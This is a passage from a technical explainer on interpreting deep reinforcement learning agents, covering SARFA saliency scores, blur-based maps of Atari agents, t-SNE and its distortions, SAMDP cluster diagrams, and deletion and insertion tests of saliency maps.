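2. Apply softmax to the other actions alone, before and after the change. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, a measure of how much they differ. Convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

   K = 1 / (1 + D)

3. Combine the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either term is low:

   S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the two-cell example, the share of "left" is 0.88 when both cells are visible. Hiding the score display lowers both Q-values by 10 and leaves the share at 0.88, so the display scores 0. Hiding the ball makes the actions tie, so the share falls to 0.5 and Δp is 0.38. With only one other action, D is 0 and K is 1, so the ball scores 0.55.

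Anyone implementing SARFA should take K from the SARFA paper. An appendix to the preprint of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* defines K as the divergence D itself, which would give the ball a score of 0 and give higher scores to features that disturb the other actions. The published version uses 1 / (1 + D) but puts the two distributions in the opposite order, which can change the result because the divergence is not symmetric.

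When Δp is small, K barely affects the score. With Δp = 0.05, lowering K from 1 to 0.5 only reduces the score from 0.095 to 0.091. The penalty for disturbing other actions therefore affects strong features much more than weak ones. The score also depends on the units of the reward. If the Q-value of "left" is 0.04 higher than that of "right", a region whose perturbation closes this gap has a Δp of 0.01. Multiplying all Q-values by 100 doesn't change how the agent plays, but it raises Δp to 0.48.

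The black pawn's irrelevance is also debatable. The pawn lowers the value of the other bishop move, so it helps explain why the agent chose one move over the other. SARFA is designed to give such features less weight, which suits explaining what makes the chosen move good but not why the agent rejected an alternative.

To test the formula, Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched the majority's choices better than the blur method's score or a plain change in Q-value did, and the harmonic mean worked better than Δp or K alone. This is evidence of plausibility, since the marks record what people consider important. For Atari, the paper gives only example frames. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, which also measures the methods' faithfulness, reports a more informative observation. None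 of the SARFA maps inspected for Pac-Man highlighted the score display, which a player does not need in order to choose a move, while the other methods' maps often did.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing features cannot show how important an empty square is, and that some removals create impossible states, such as Pong without a paddle. SARFA also tests each feature separately, so if either of two cells is enough to produce the agent's choice, it gives both a score of zero.

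The scores below show how each method would treat the example, assuming that a blur erases an object completely. Scores can only be compared meaningfully within a row.

| Method | What it changes | What it measures | Ball | Score display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Random combinations of regions | Average Q-value of the chosen action | 7 | 11 |
| Occlusion | One patch at a time | Fall in that Q-value | 2 | 10 |
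| Blur | One blurred spot at a time | Squared changes in all outputs | 2 | 100 |
| LIME | Random combinations of superpixels | Weights of a linear model of that Q-value | 2 | 10 |
| SARFA | One feature at a time | Fall in the chosen action's share, reduced if other actions change | 0.55 | 0 |

### Action probabilities and continuous actions

Many agents output action probabilities instead of Q-values. A map of the chosen action's probability explains behaviour directly, and all the methods above can produce one. But a probability near 0 or 1 changes little when the logit changes. Lowering the chosen action's logit by 2 takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.12, but from 0.999 only to 0.993. The same evidence therefore looks trivial when the agent is almost certain. This may be why Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits.

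Beechey and colleagues divide the action probability among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a car turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance on a sign, and otherwise chooses at random. This is another "a or b" agent, so occlusion gives both features a score of zero. The Shapley values are 0.25 each, which add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 to 1. They represent a hidden feature by averaging the agent's behaviour over states it visits that share the known features. This avoids artificial black patches, but with thousands of pixels it would be hard to find enough matching frames.

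Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, do not come from a fixed list of options. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* notes that the methods it tests need further adjustment for them. A raw RISE score makes little sense for an angle, because a larger angle does not mean stronger support for the action. Subtracting the average angle when a region is hidden from the average when it is visible would at least show in which direction the region shifts the steering. SARFA compares the chosen action with the other actions, so it would need a substitute for that comparison.

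### What the blur maps showed in Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to study agents that played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders better than human baselines. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent's output depended on little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. They had earlier guessed, from watching it play, that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

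The map alone doesn't support that conclusion. The method blurs only the current frame, and these agents have a memory, so the agent could have inferred the ball's path from earlier frames. When Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory's values by 1%, the Pong and Breakout agents' policies changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. Playing the agent against a different opponent would test the conclusion more directly.

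In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a particular alien while the agent was lining up a shot, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien after the shot, when a reward was imminent. This suggested that the agent aimed at individual targets instead of firing into dense groups.

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces along the top and destroys many bricks. The tunnel's location appeared abruptly in the critic's map and stayed there for about 70 frames, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected it to stand out from early in the game. The map shows that the agent's estimate of future reward depended on that part of the wall. A claim that the agent was steering the ball there would be about the actor, and experiments in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* challenge claims of this kind.

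Greydanus and colleagues also compared versions of each agent saved every ten million frames of training. Untrained agents' maps were diffuse. In a blog post, Greydanus describes the Breakout agent as depending first on the paddle and ball, probably to return the ball, and later on the tunnel. The Space Invaders agent went from depending on its own ship to depending on specific enemies. The Pong agent changed only slightly. The researchers gave every version frames from games played by the fully trained agents, which kept the comparison fair but included situations the early versions would rarely have reached themselves.

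*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most such studies rely on looking at a few maps from a single agent. It describes a more quantitative comparison from 2021, in which the saliency maps of Atari agents became more similar to human gaze records during training, and this increase in similarity was associated with better play.

The maps of weak agents suggested specific faults. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents depended on the corridors and ignored the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In Enduro, their agent depended on the distant mountains instead of the car it needed to avoid.

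In one experiment, researchers tested the maps in a case where they knew the right answer in advance. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's preferred move, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. The researchers also tested whether students could use the maps to tell the agents apart. The result shows that the method can detect a strong dependence on a fixed part of the screen, but it is harder to detect dependence on a ball whose path the agent partly remembers.

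## How t-SNE maps an agent's game states

An Atari agent makes fifteen decisions a second, and a saliency map covers only one of them. t-SNE can show a couple of hours of play in a single picture. Each dot is a game state, and states that the network represents similarly lie close together. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method for data of any kind and tested it on several datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs of faces.

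For a DQN, t-SNE's input is usually the activations of the last hidden layer. That layer has 512 units in the networks discussed below, so each game state is a point in 512 dimensions. A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between these points, so t-SNE distorts most of them to keep each point near its closest neighbours.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Imagine that each state i picks one other state at random as its neighbour, with a strong preference for nearby ones. The probability that it picks state j is

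p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the list of activations for state i, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two such lists, and the sum runs over all states except i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on state i. Its width σᵢ controls how quickly the preference fades with distance. If there are only three other states, at distances 1, 2 and 4, doubling the width spreads the probability out:

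| Distance from state i | Probability with σ = 1 | Probability with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.817 | 0.543 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.373 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.083 |
| Perplexity | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The last row is the perplexity, 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities. If k neighbours were equally likely and all others had probability zero, the perplexity would be k, so it is a smooth count of neighbours. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole map, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm finds the bell curve width that gives each state this perplexity. States in crowded regions get narrow curves and isolated states get wide ones, so the probabilities no longer reflect how crowded each region was.

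The two directions can disagree, because an isolated state may have a close neighbour that has many closer neighbours of its own. t-SNE averages them:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of states. These similarities add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. Every state's own similarities add up to at least 1/(2n), which keeps even an outlier attached to something. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form because, under a simpler one, an outlier's position would hardly affect the result.

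### Placing the states on a plane

Each state also gets a position yᵢ on the plane, and t-SNE computes a second set of similarities from these positions:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This formula uses a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. The slower fall-off is needed because a plane has far too little room for all the points at a moderate distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024 but the area of a disc by only 4. Earlier methods of this type squashed the moderately distant points together in the middle, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem.

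The t-distribution's slow fall-off lets moderately different points move much further apart. If we ignore the denominator, two points with a similarity of 0.1 are 1.5 units apart under a Gaussian and 3 units apart under the t-distribution. For a similarity of 0.01, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. Some of the white space between clusters in a t-SNE map therefore comes from this formula.

The algorithm looks for positions that make the two sets of similarities match. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses:

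C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE's loss function penalises separating similar states more than placing dissimilar states close together. If two states have a similarity of 0.1 in the data but only 0.01 on the map, their term in the sum is 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. If two states have a similarity of 0.01 in the data but 0.1 on the map, their term is 0.01 × ln 0.1 = −0.023.

The negative term does not reward placing dissimilar states close together, because map similarities add up to 1 and the extra 0.09 must come from other pairs, whose terms then rise. Adding q − p to each term accounts for this and leaves the total unchanged, since the additions cancel over the whole map. The adjusted term is 0.14 for the similar states placed far apart and 0.067 for the dissimilar states placed close together. The difference grows with the size of the error. When p is 0.1 and q is 0.0001, the term is 0.59, but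 when the values are swapped it is 0.10. t-SNE therefore penalises separating similar states more than it penalises placing dissimilar ones close together.

To reduce the cost, the algorithm computes its gradient for each point:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Each pair of points behaves as if a spring connected them. If the pair is too far apart for its similarity, p is larger than q and the spring pulls. If it is too close, the spring pushes. Moving every point a small step against the gradient lowers the cost. (The pseudocode in van der Maaten and Hinton's paper adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would raise the cost if the step size is positive.)

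The points start at random positions close to the origin, and van der Maaten and Hinton moved them 1,000 times. For the first 50 steps they multiplied all the pᵢⱼ by 4, which they call early exaggeration. This pulls the clusters tight and leaves empty space between them, so whole clusters can move around into a good arrangement. The procedure may still settle in a local minimum, a layout that no small step improves, and a different random start can lead to a different layout.

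The basic algorithm compares every pair of points, which becomes impractical above about 10,000 points. A set of 120,000 game states has about 7.2 billion pairs. Researchers who map agents therefore usually use the Barnes–Hut version, which approximates the forces from distant groups of points. They also tend to reduce the number of dimensions first with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

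### Reading neighbourhoods, sizes and gaps

A t-SNE map is most reliable in showing which points are close neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits with a variant of the algorithm that also uses 54,000 digits not shown on the map. When they classified each digit by its nearest neighbour, the error rate was 5.13% on the two-dimensional map and 5.75% on the original 784 pixels, so the map preserved the neighbourhoods that matter for telling digits apart.

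Larger features are harder to interpret. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran the algorithm on artificial data whose true shape they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map. This happens because t-SNE gives every point the same perplexity, so the map doesn't reliably show a cluster's size or density.

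Distances between clusters were unreliable too. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the arrangement well. If a map of Breakout shows "ball above the bricks" far from "ball near the paddle", the gap does not mean that the network represents the two situations as very different.

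A t-SNE map can show clusters that do not exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, and a map with a perplexity of 2 showed distinct clumps. Repeating the run only sometimes reveals that a shape is unreliable. For points along a knotted loop, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave two closed circles and three different broken shapes, while five runs at 50 gave the same picture apart from rotation and reflection. Runs that agree can still all have the same distortion, because they use the same formula.

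### Proofs about clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. Their proof concerns the early exaggeration phase. They also found a connection to spectral clustering, an established method that groups points by their links to one another. These results show that clusters in the data will appear in the map if they are far enough apart, but someone looking at a map of an agent's game states has to infer the reverse, from clusters in the map to clusters in the data.

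*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the strength of a clustering in the data cannot be inferred from the map. The main reason is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the formula for p(j|i) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the similarities, and therefore the possible maps, stay the same.

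Suppose the squared distance is 1 between states in the same cluster and 25 between states in different clusters, so the clusters are five times as far apart as their members. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,025, or distances of about 31.6 and 32.0. All the states are now almost equally far from one another, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that any dataset with clusters has "impostors" that produce the same maps with arbitrarily weak separation. They built one from real measurements of 2,638 cells. It kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours, but the map misrepresented how much closer those neighbours were than other cells.

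This invariance may help to reveal clusters beneath noise, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. But it also means that researchers should measure separation in the original activations before claiming that an agent sharply distinguishes two situations. One measure is the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means almost no separation. Applying PCA before t-SNE makes the invariance inexact, but in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

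t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the map showed both. Adding one point at the overall mean destroyed the pattern, because in so many dimensions this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others. They chose it deliberately to cause damage, and nothing suggests that ordinary game states would do the same.

t-SNE can hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE map of a large dataset can separate a point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however extreme the point is in the data. In practice, the separation seldom exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA mostly kept them apart. t-SNE is therefore not a reliable way to find a rare and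 strange state in an agent's games.

### Two hours of Space Invaders

The best-known t-SNE map of an agent's game states is in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the DQN to 49 games. They let the agent play Space Invaders for two hours of game time, ran t-SNE on the last hidden layer's activations for every state, and coloured each point by the network's estimate of the state's value.

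States that looked alike mostly lay close together, as the researchers expected. The colours showed high values both for screens full of aliens and for those with hardly any left. According to Mnih and colleagues, the agent had learned that clearing a screen brings a new, full one. Half-cleared screens had lower values because less reward was immediately available.

Mnih and colleagues also found neighbouring states that look different but have similar expected rewards. In their example, the screens differ in the orange bunkers that shelter the player's ship, but the bunkers matter little near the end of a level. They take this as a sign that the network represents what is useful for playing, rather than only how the screen looks.

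The colours are weaker evidence than they appear, because a DQN computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant. Two states with nearly the same activations must therefore have nearly the same Q-values, so neighbouring points tend to have similar colours even if the network's weights are random. The pattern is informative only when the values make sense for the game, as they do for nearly cleared screens.

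Neighbouring states that look different are more interesting, because visual similarity cannot explain why they are close together. But a few chosen screenshots do not show how common such pairs are, and the claim that the bunkers matter little late in a level is an interpretation. Painting out the bunkers in late frames would test it, since the state value should hardly change if the claim is right.

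Mnih and colleagues also gave the network states from games that people had played, and mapped the resulting activations together with those from the agent's own games. They concluded that the network's representations generalize to states produced by other players. This kind of comparison separates how the network represents states from which states it visits.

### Strategies in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

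Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used t-SNE to describe how DQNs play. For each of three games, they recorded 120,000 states, a little over two hours of play at fifteen decisions a second, with 512 activations per state. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then ran Barnes–Hut t-SNE.

To help interpret the map, the researchers wrote programs to extract facts from each screen, such as the position of the ball or the number of lives, and coloured the points by these facts. Clicking on a point brought up its screen and a gradient-based saliency map. They also made three-dimensional maps with arrows from each state to the next.

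In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The clusters differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was complete, then moved to clusters in which the ball bounced above or below the remaining bricks. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a two-stage policy of digging the tunnel and then keeping the ball above the wall. In reinforcement learning, a stretch of behaviour with its own starting and stopping conditions is called an option or a skill.

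Colouring the points on the map by time also revealed a weakness in the agent. When few bricks were left, it kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting anything.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for air. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The clusters in its t-SNE map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver. Yet having a diver on board did not raise the estimated value, and the agent never collected more than two divers or visited the bottom of the screen. Zahavy and colleagues link this behavior to the rewards. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, whereas divers earn points only after the submarine has collected six and surfaced, and the training procedure reduces that large bonus.

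In Pacman, the states clustered by the number of pellets left and the agent's location. The agent collected the four bonus pellets in a particular order, and a separate chart of collection times showed the same order. The chart does not depend on the map or the activations, so it independently supports the claim about the agent's behaviour.

At the start of a game there are no earlier frames, so the program fills the frame stack with blank ones. These opening states formed their own small regions on the maps, and their value estimates were wrong. Zahavy and colleagues suggest repeating the first frame instead of using blanks. The finding is useful for debugging an agent, though the separate regions are unsurprising because a stack with blank frames looks unlike any other.

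### Turning the map into a decision process

Reading a t-SNE map by hand takes time and experience. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, automated this for Breakout and Pacman, and Zahavy and colleagues developed the method further. The result is a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), a small diagram in which each node is a cluster of states and each arrow is a skill that takes the agent from one cluster to another.

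The method has four main steps:

1. Describe each state by its two t-SNE coordinates and its estimated value.
2. Group the states with a version of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. This version also considers the states just before and after, so that consecutive states tend to share a cluster.
3. Count how often the agent moves from each cluster to each other one, how long it takes and how much reward it collects on the way.
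4. Repeat with different settings and keep the model that scores best on criteria such as simplicity.

Ben Zrihem and colleagues used 20 clusters. In Breakout, one cluster contained the states where the agent digs the left tunnel and had a single main exit, while others had several exits and blurrier average screens. Both papers treat having only a few arrows out of each cluster as evidence that the agent has divided the game into distinct skills.

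Some of that sparseness comes from the method. Step 2 favours clusters that the agent stays in for a while. Ben Zrihem and colleagues then kept the model with the lowest entropy, meaning the one with the most predictable exits. The later version used four criteria, including entropy, and also removed transitions with a probability below 0.1 and ignored very short skills. A diagram produced this way will look orderly even if the agent's play is somewhat less orderly.

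To test a model, the researchers compared two estimates of each cluster's value. One is the average of the DQN's own estimates. The other comes from the diagram. If v lists the cluster values, r the rewards collected on leaving each cluster, P the transition probabilities and k the length of a skill, then

v = r + γᵏPv, so v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. (Both papers print a plus sign in place of the minus, which does not solve the equation.) The two estimates were very similar. Zahavy and colleagues also built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen one on the criteria. Random clusters are an easy opponent, however, because they ignore both what is on the screen and what happened a moment earlier. Clusters made from raw pixels would be a harder one.

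Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict bad games. They built it from 100 games, then estimated its transitions separately from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of them. In 60 new games, they raised an alarm as soon as the agent's path looked more like the low-scoring group. The games without an alarm scored above the overall average by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The agent played no better, because the gain comes from leaving out the games with an alarm, but the result shows that the model can help detect trouble in games that were not used to build it. A falling state value might give the same warning with less computation, so it would be a natural baseline.

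### From a cluster to a strategy

A cluster is a set of states with similar activations. Calling it a strategy adds a claim about why the agent acts as it does, but several more ordinary causes can produce the same cluster.

Closeness in time can also produce clusters. Successive frame stacks share three of their four frames, so consecutive states give any network very similar inputs. With a perplexity of 30, a state's effective neighbours could be the fifteen states before it and the fifteen after it, which is one second of play in each direction. Clusters would then be scenes from particular games. A cluster that draws on many games is better evidence, provided those games did not all follow the same course. Games can easily repeat, since the Atari emulator is deterministic and a DQN nearly always makes the same move in the same state.

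The rules of the game can also create patterns on the map. Bricks in Breakout do not reappear, so a player who finishes a tunnel cannot go back to an unfinished one on the same wall. The map would show this one-way path even if the agent dug the tunnel by accident. Similarly, the number of pellets in Pacman can only fall within a level. The agent's preference shows in the choices that the rules leave open, such as digging on the left in game after game, and one can count those choices without a map.

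The interpretation of the clusters also depends on the researcher's labels. Zahavy and colleagues chose which facts to extract about each game state, then named clusters after the facts that fitted. A fact they didn't extract might have divided the points equally well.

Even a correctly named cluster shows only that the network distinguishes a situation, not that its policy uses the distinction. The Seaquest agent's activations, for example, separated states with a diver from states without one, yet its value estimates barely differed between the two, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

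Zahavy and colleagues report one observation that seems to reflect more than how the states look. A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball pass through a tunnel that is not quite finished. These states formed their own cluster, with values as high as those for a completed tunnel. The researchers conclude that the network's representation depends on how the game unfolds as well as on the pixels. However, a ball above an almost intact wall also looks unusual, so raw pixels might separate these states too. The high values are therefore stronger evidence than the separate cluster.

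### Which vectors go into the map

t-SNE is model-agnostic, but the maps of Mnih and Zahavy and their colleagues are not black-box explanations, because they need hidden activations. Applying the method to a new type of agent also requires decisions about its architecture. A dueling network computes the state value and the advantages in separate branches, and a map of one branch may group states differently from a map of the other. For an agent with a memory, the activations depend on earlier frames, so the same screen can appear in several places.

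One of the two ways to make a map without looking inside the network is to use the Q-values as the vectors. This map still describes the agent, but with four actions it reduces 512 numbers to four, and two situations that the network represents quite differently will coincide if their Q-values match.

t-SNE can instead be applied to the pixels, which groups the screens by appearance alone, so the map cannot show why the agent acts as it does. The map still reflects the agent's behaviour, because the policy determines which screens occur. For example, if the agent never dives to the seabed, the map will contain no screens of the seabed.

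### Controls for a map of activations

The pixel map is useful as a control because it shows how much of the grouping was already in the input. Each of the other explanations has a control as well:

| What else could explain the cluster | How to check |
|---|---|
| The screens look alike | Run t-SNE on the raw pixels of the same frame stacks |
| The architecture groups these states without any training | Run it on the activations of an untrained network for the same states |
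| The states are consecutive moments of one game | Count the games in the cluster, and repeat the map with states sampled further apart |
| The random start or the perplexity produced it | Repeat the map with several of each |
| The projection created or exaggerated the gap | Cluster the activations before projection, and measure the separation there |

The first two controls matter most for claims about learning. Even an untrained network turns similar pictures into similar activations, so its map may already have clear clusters. Only the differences between its map and the trained network's map can be due to training. Zahavy and colleagues report neither control, so it is unclear how much of the structure in their maps the DQN learned.

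*Policy Distillation* (2015) contains a partial check of this kind. It maps activations from the first layer and the last hidden layer of a network that had learned to play ten Atari games by imitating other agents. The first layer's activations grouped by game, but the paper notes that this may be because the games' images differ so much. In the last hidden layer, the games were still separate but varied more within each game, which the paper attributes to differences in the outputs. Since the games were already separate in the first layer, their separation in the last hidden layer is not evidence of learning, though the change between layers might be.

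*Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018) comes close to the second control. It applies t-SNE to three policies for a cube-collecting drone: a good one, one trained too little to learn the task, and one that avoids cubes on its left by design. Such a comparison is cleanest if every network receives the same recorded states, as in Greydanus and colleagues' comparison of partly trained agents. If each policy supplies its own states, the maps may differ only because the policies reached different states.

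Comparing two maps by eye is unreliable because t-SNE can rotate, reflect and rearrange the clusters between runs. It is safer to list each state's 30 nearest neighbours by activations and its 30 nearest by pixels, leave out states from the same few seconds of play, and count how many appear on both lists. A high overlap means that the network mostly groups states by appearance. A low overlap that falls further during training would support Mnih and colleagues' claim that the network learns to represent what is useful for playing. This test doesn't use a projection, so t-SNE's distortions don't affect it.

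Clustering the activations before projecting them has the same advantage. Ben Zrihem and colleagues clustered the two-dimensional map, so any gap that t-SNE created or exaggerated became a boundary between "skills". Zahavy and colleagues also tried clustering the activations directly, but preferred the t-SNE coordinates because they were fast and gave nice results. If the clusters are fixed first, the map can serve as an illustration. When a cluster appears on it in several pieces, readers can see that the projection may have split it, and are less likely to mistake the pieces for separate skills.

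## Deletion and insertion as tests of a saliency map

Saliency maps need controls, just as t-SNE maps do. The usual control is the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first. If the ranking is right, the network's output should fall quickly.

A deletion test removes pixels to evaluate an existing saliency map, such as one made by RISE, LIME or SARFA, whereas occlusion removes them to make the map.

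### Drawing the curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the test for colour photographs. They went through the locations in a picture from most to least important, replaced a 9 by 9 patch of pixels at each one with random values, and recorded the classifier's output each time. They stopped after 100 patches, about 16% of the picture. Their score is the average fall in output:

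AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

Here x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k replacements and L is the total number of replacements. AOPC is the area over the perturbation curve, and a good map has a large AOPC. Samek and colleagues averaged it over 5,040 images and compared it with the result of replacing patches in random order, which shows how much damage alone lowers the output.

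Petsiuk and colleagues measure the area under the curve instead, and continue until nothing is left:

1. Record the output for the intact image.
2. Set the next N pixels in the map's ranking to zero and record the output again.
3. Repeat until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means that the output fell early. Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a good map has a large area.

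### The same map quality, different areas

The area under the deletion curve depends on the agent as well as on how the saliency map ranks the cells. In the three-cell example used earlier to explain RISE, one agent outputs 1 if it can see cell a or cell b, the other outputs 1 only if it can see both, and cell c is irrelevant. RISE correctly ranks a and b above c for both agents. Removing a, b and c in that order gives outputs of 1, 1, 0, 0 for the "or" agent and 1, 0, 0, 0 for the "and" agent. With straight lines between the points, the areas are 0.50 and 0.17.

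The two maps are equally correct, so the difference in area comes from the agents. The "or" agent can still use b after a is removed. We can therefore use the areas to compare two maps of the same output on the same frame, but a smaller area for one agent than for another does not mean its map is better.

Other rankings show why it helps to run both tests. The insertion areas below start from a black screen.

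| Ranking | Deletion, "or" | Deletion, "and" | Insertion, "or" | Insertion, "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (correct) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| a, c, b | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| c, a, b | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The second ranking wrongly puts b last. For the "and" agent, insertion detects this error but deletion does not, because the output is already zero once a is removed. Deletion detects it for the "or" agent, where insertion fails because the output is already 1 once a is restored.

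Samek and colleagues compared the AOPC of one classifier at different stages of training. They found that it correlated with the classifier's performance and suggested that heat maps might help to assess a network. But a classifier usually becomes more confident as it learns, so its output starts higher and can fall further. This would raise the AOPC even if the maps were no better.

With agents, the test also has to measure the same output that the map explains. In the earlier two-action example, Q(left) was 10s + 2b and Q(right) was 10s, where s stood for the score display and b for the ball. A map that ranks the ball first correctly explains why the agent moves left. If the test measures the gap between the Q-values as a share of its starting value, this map has a deletion area of 0.17, and a map that ranks the score display first has 0.50. If the test measures Q(left) instead, the areas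 are 0.44 and 0.22, so the map that explains the move does worse on the test.

### RISE's scores on ImageNet

Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to compare RISE with three other methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The methods explained the outputs of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The sliding window in the table is a form of occlusion that covers part of the image with a 64 by 64 pixel square.

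| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE had the best score in every column, even against Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, but some of the margins were small. On VGG16, RISE's deletion score was 0.003 better than LIME's, and its standard deviation over three runs was almost as large. RISE also used more masked images per photograph than LIME on ResNet50, 8,000 compared with 1,000.

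The table has no random ranking for comparison, which makes the deletion scores hard to interpret. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) included a random mask in a similar test on ImageNet with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Most methods did no better than the random mask on deletion, and the paper calls the measure uninformative in most cases.

### What replaces the missing pixels

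A deletion test has to replace each removed pixel with something. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image. Restoring an oval region on a plain background might make a classifier predict a balloon, and blur reduces this risk because the restored region has no sharp outline.

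On most Atari screens, painting an area black erases the object there, as it does in RISE's masks, while a grey square or a patch of noise adds something new. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* deletes features by painting them black and, as a second option, by replacing them with random noise, so that its results depend less on either method.

Black still has a meaning in a game, though. Blacking out part of the wall in Breakout produces a screen the agent could see during play, when some bricks are already gone. If the Q-values rise, the agent may be responding to an opening in the wall rather than to missing information about the bricks.

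Blacking out pixels doesn't change gaps that are already black, which is a problem for the deletion test as it is for RISE. If a map correctly ranks such a gap first, the first removals have no effect, and the map gets a worse area under the deletion curve than one that ignored the gap. Replacing pixels with noise would fill the gap in, so if the black and noise versions of the test give very different results, the altered frames are worth checking.

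### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

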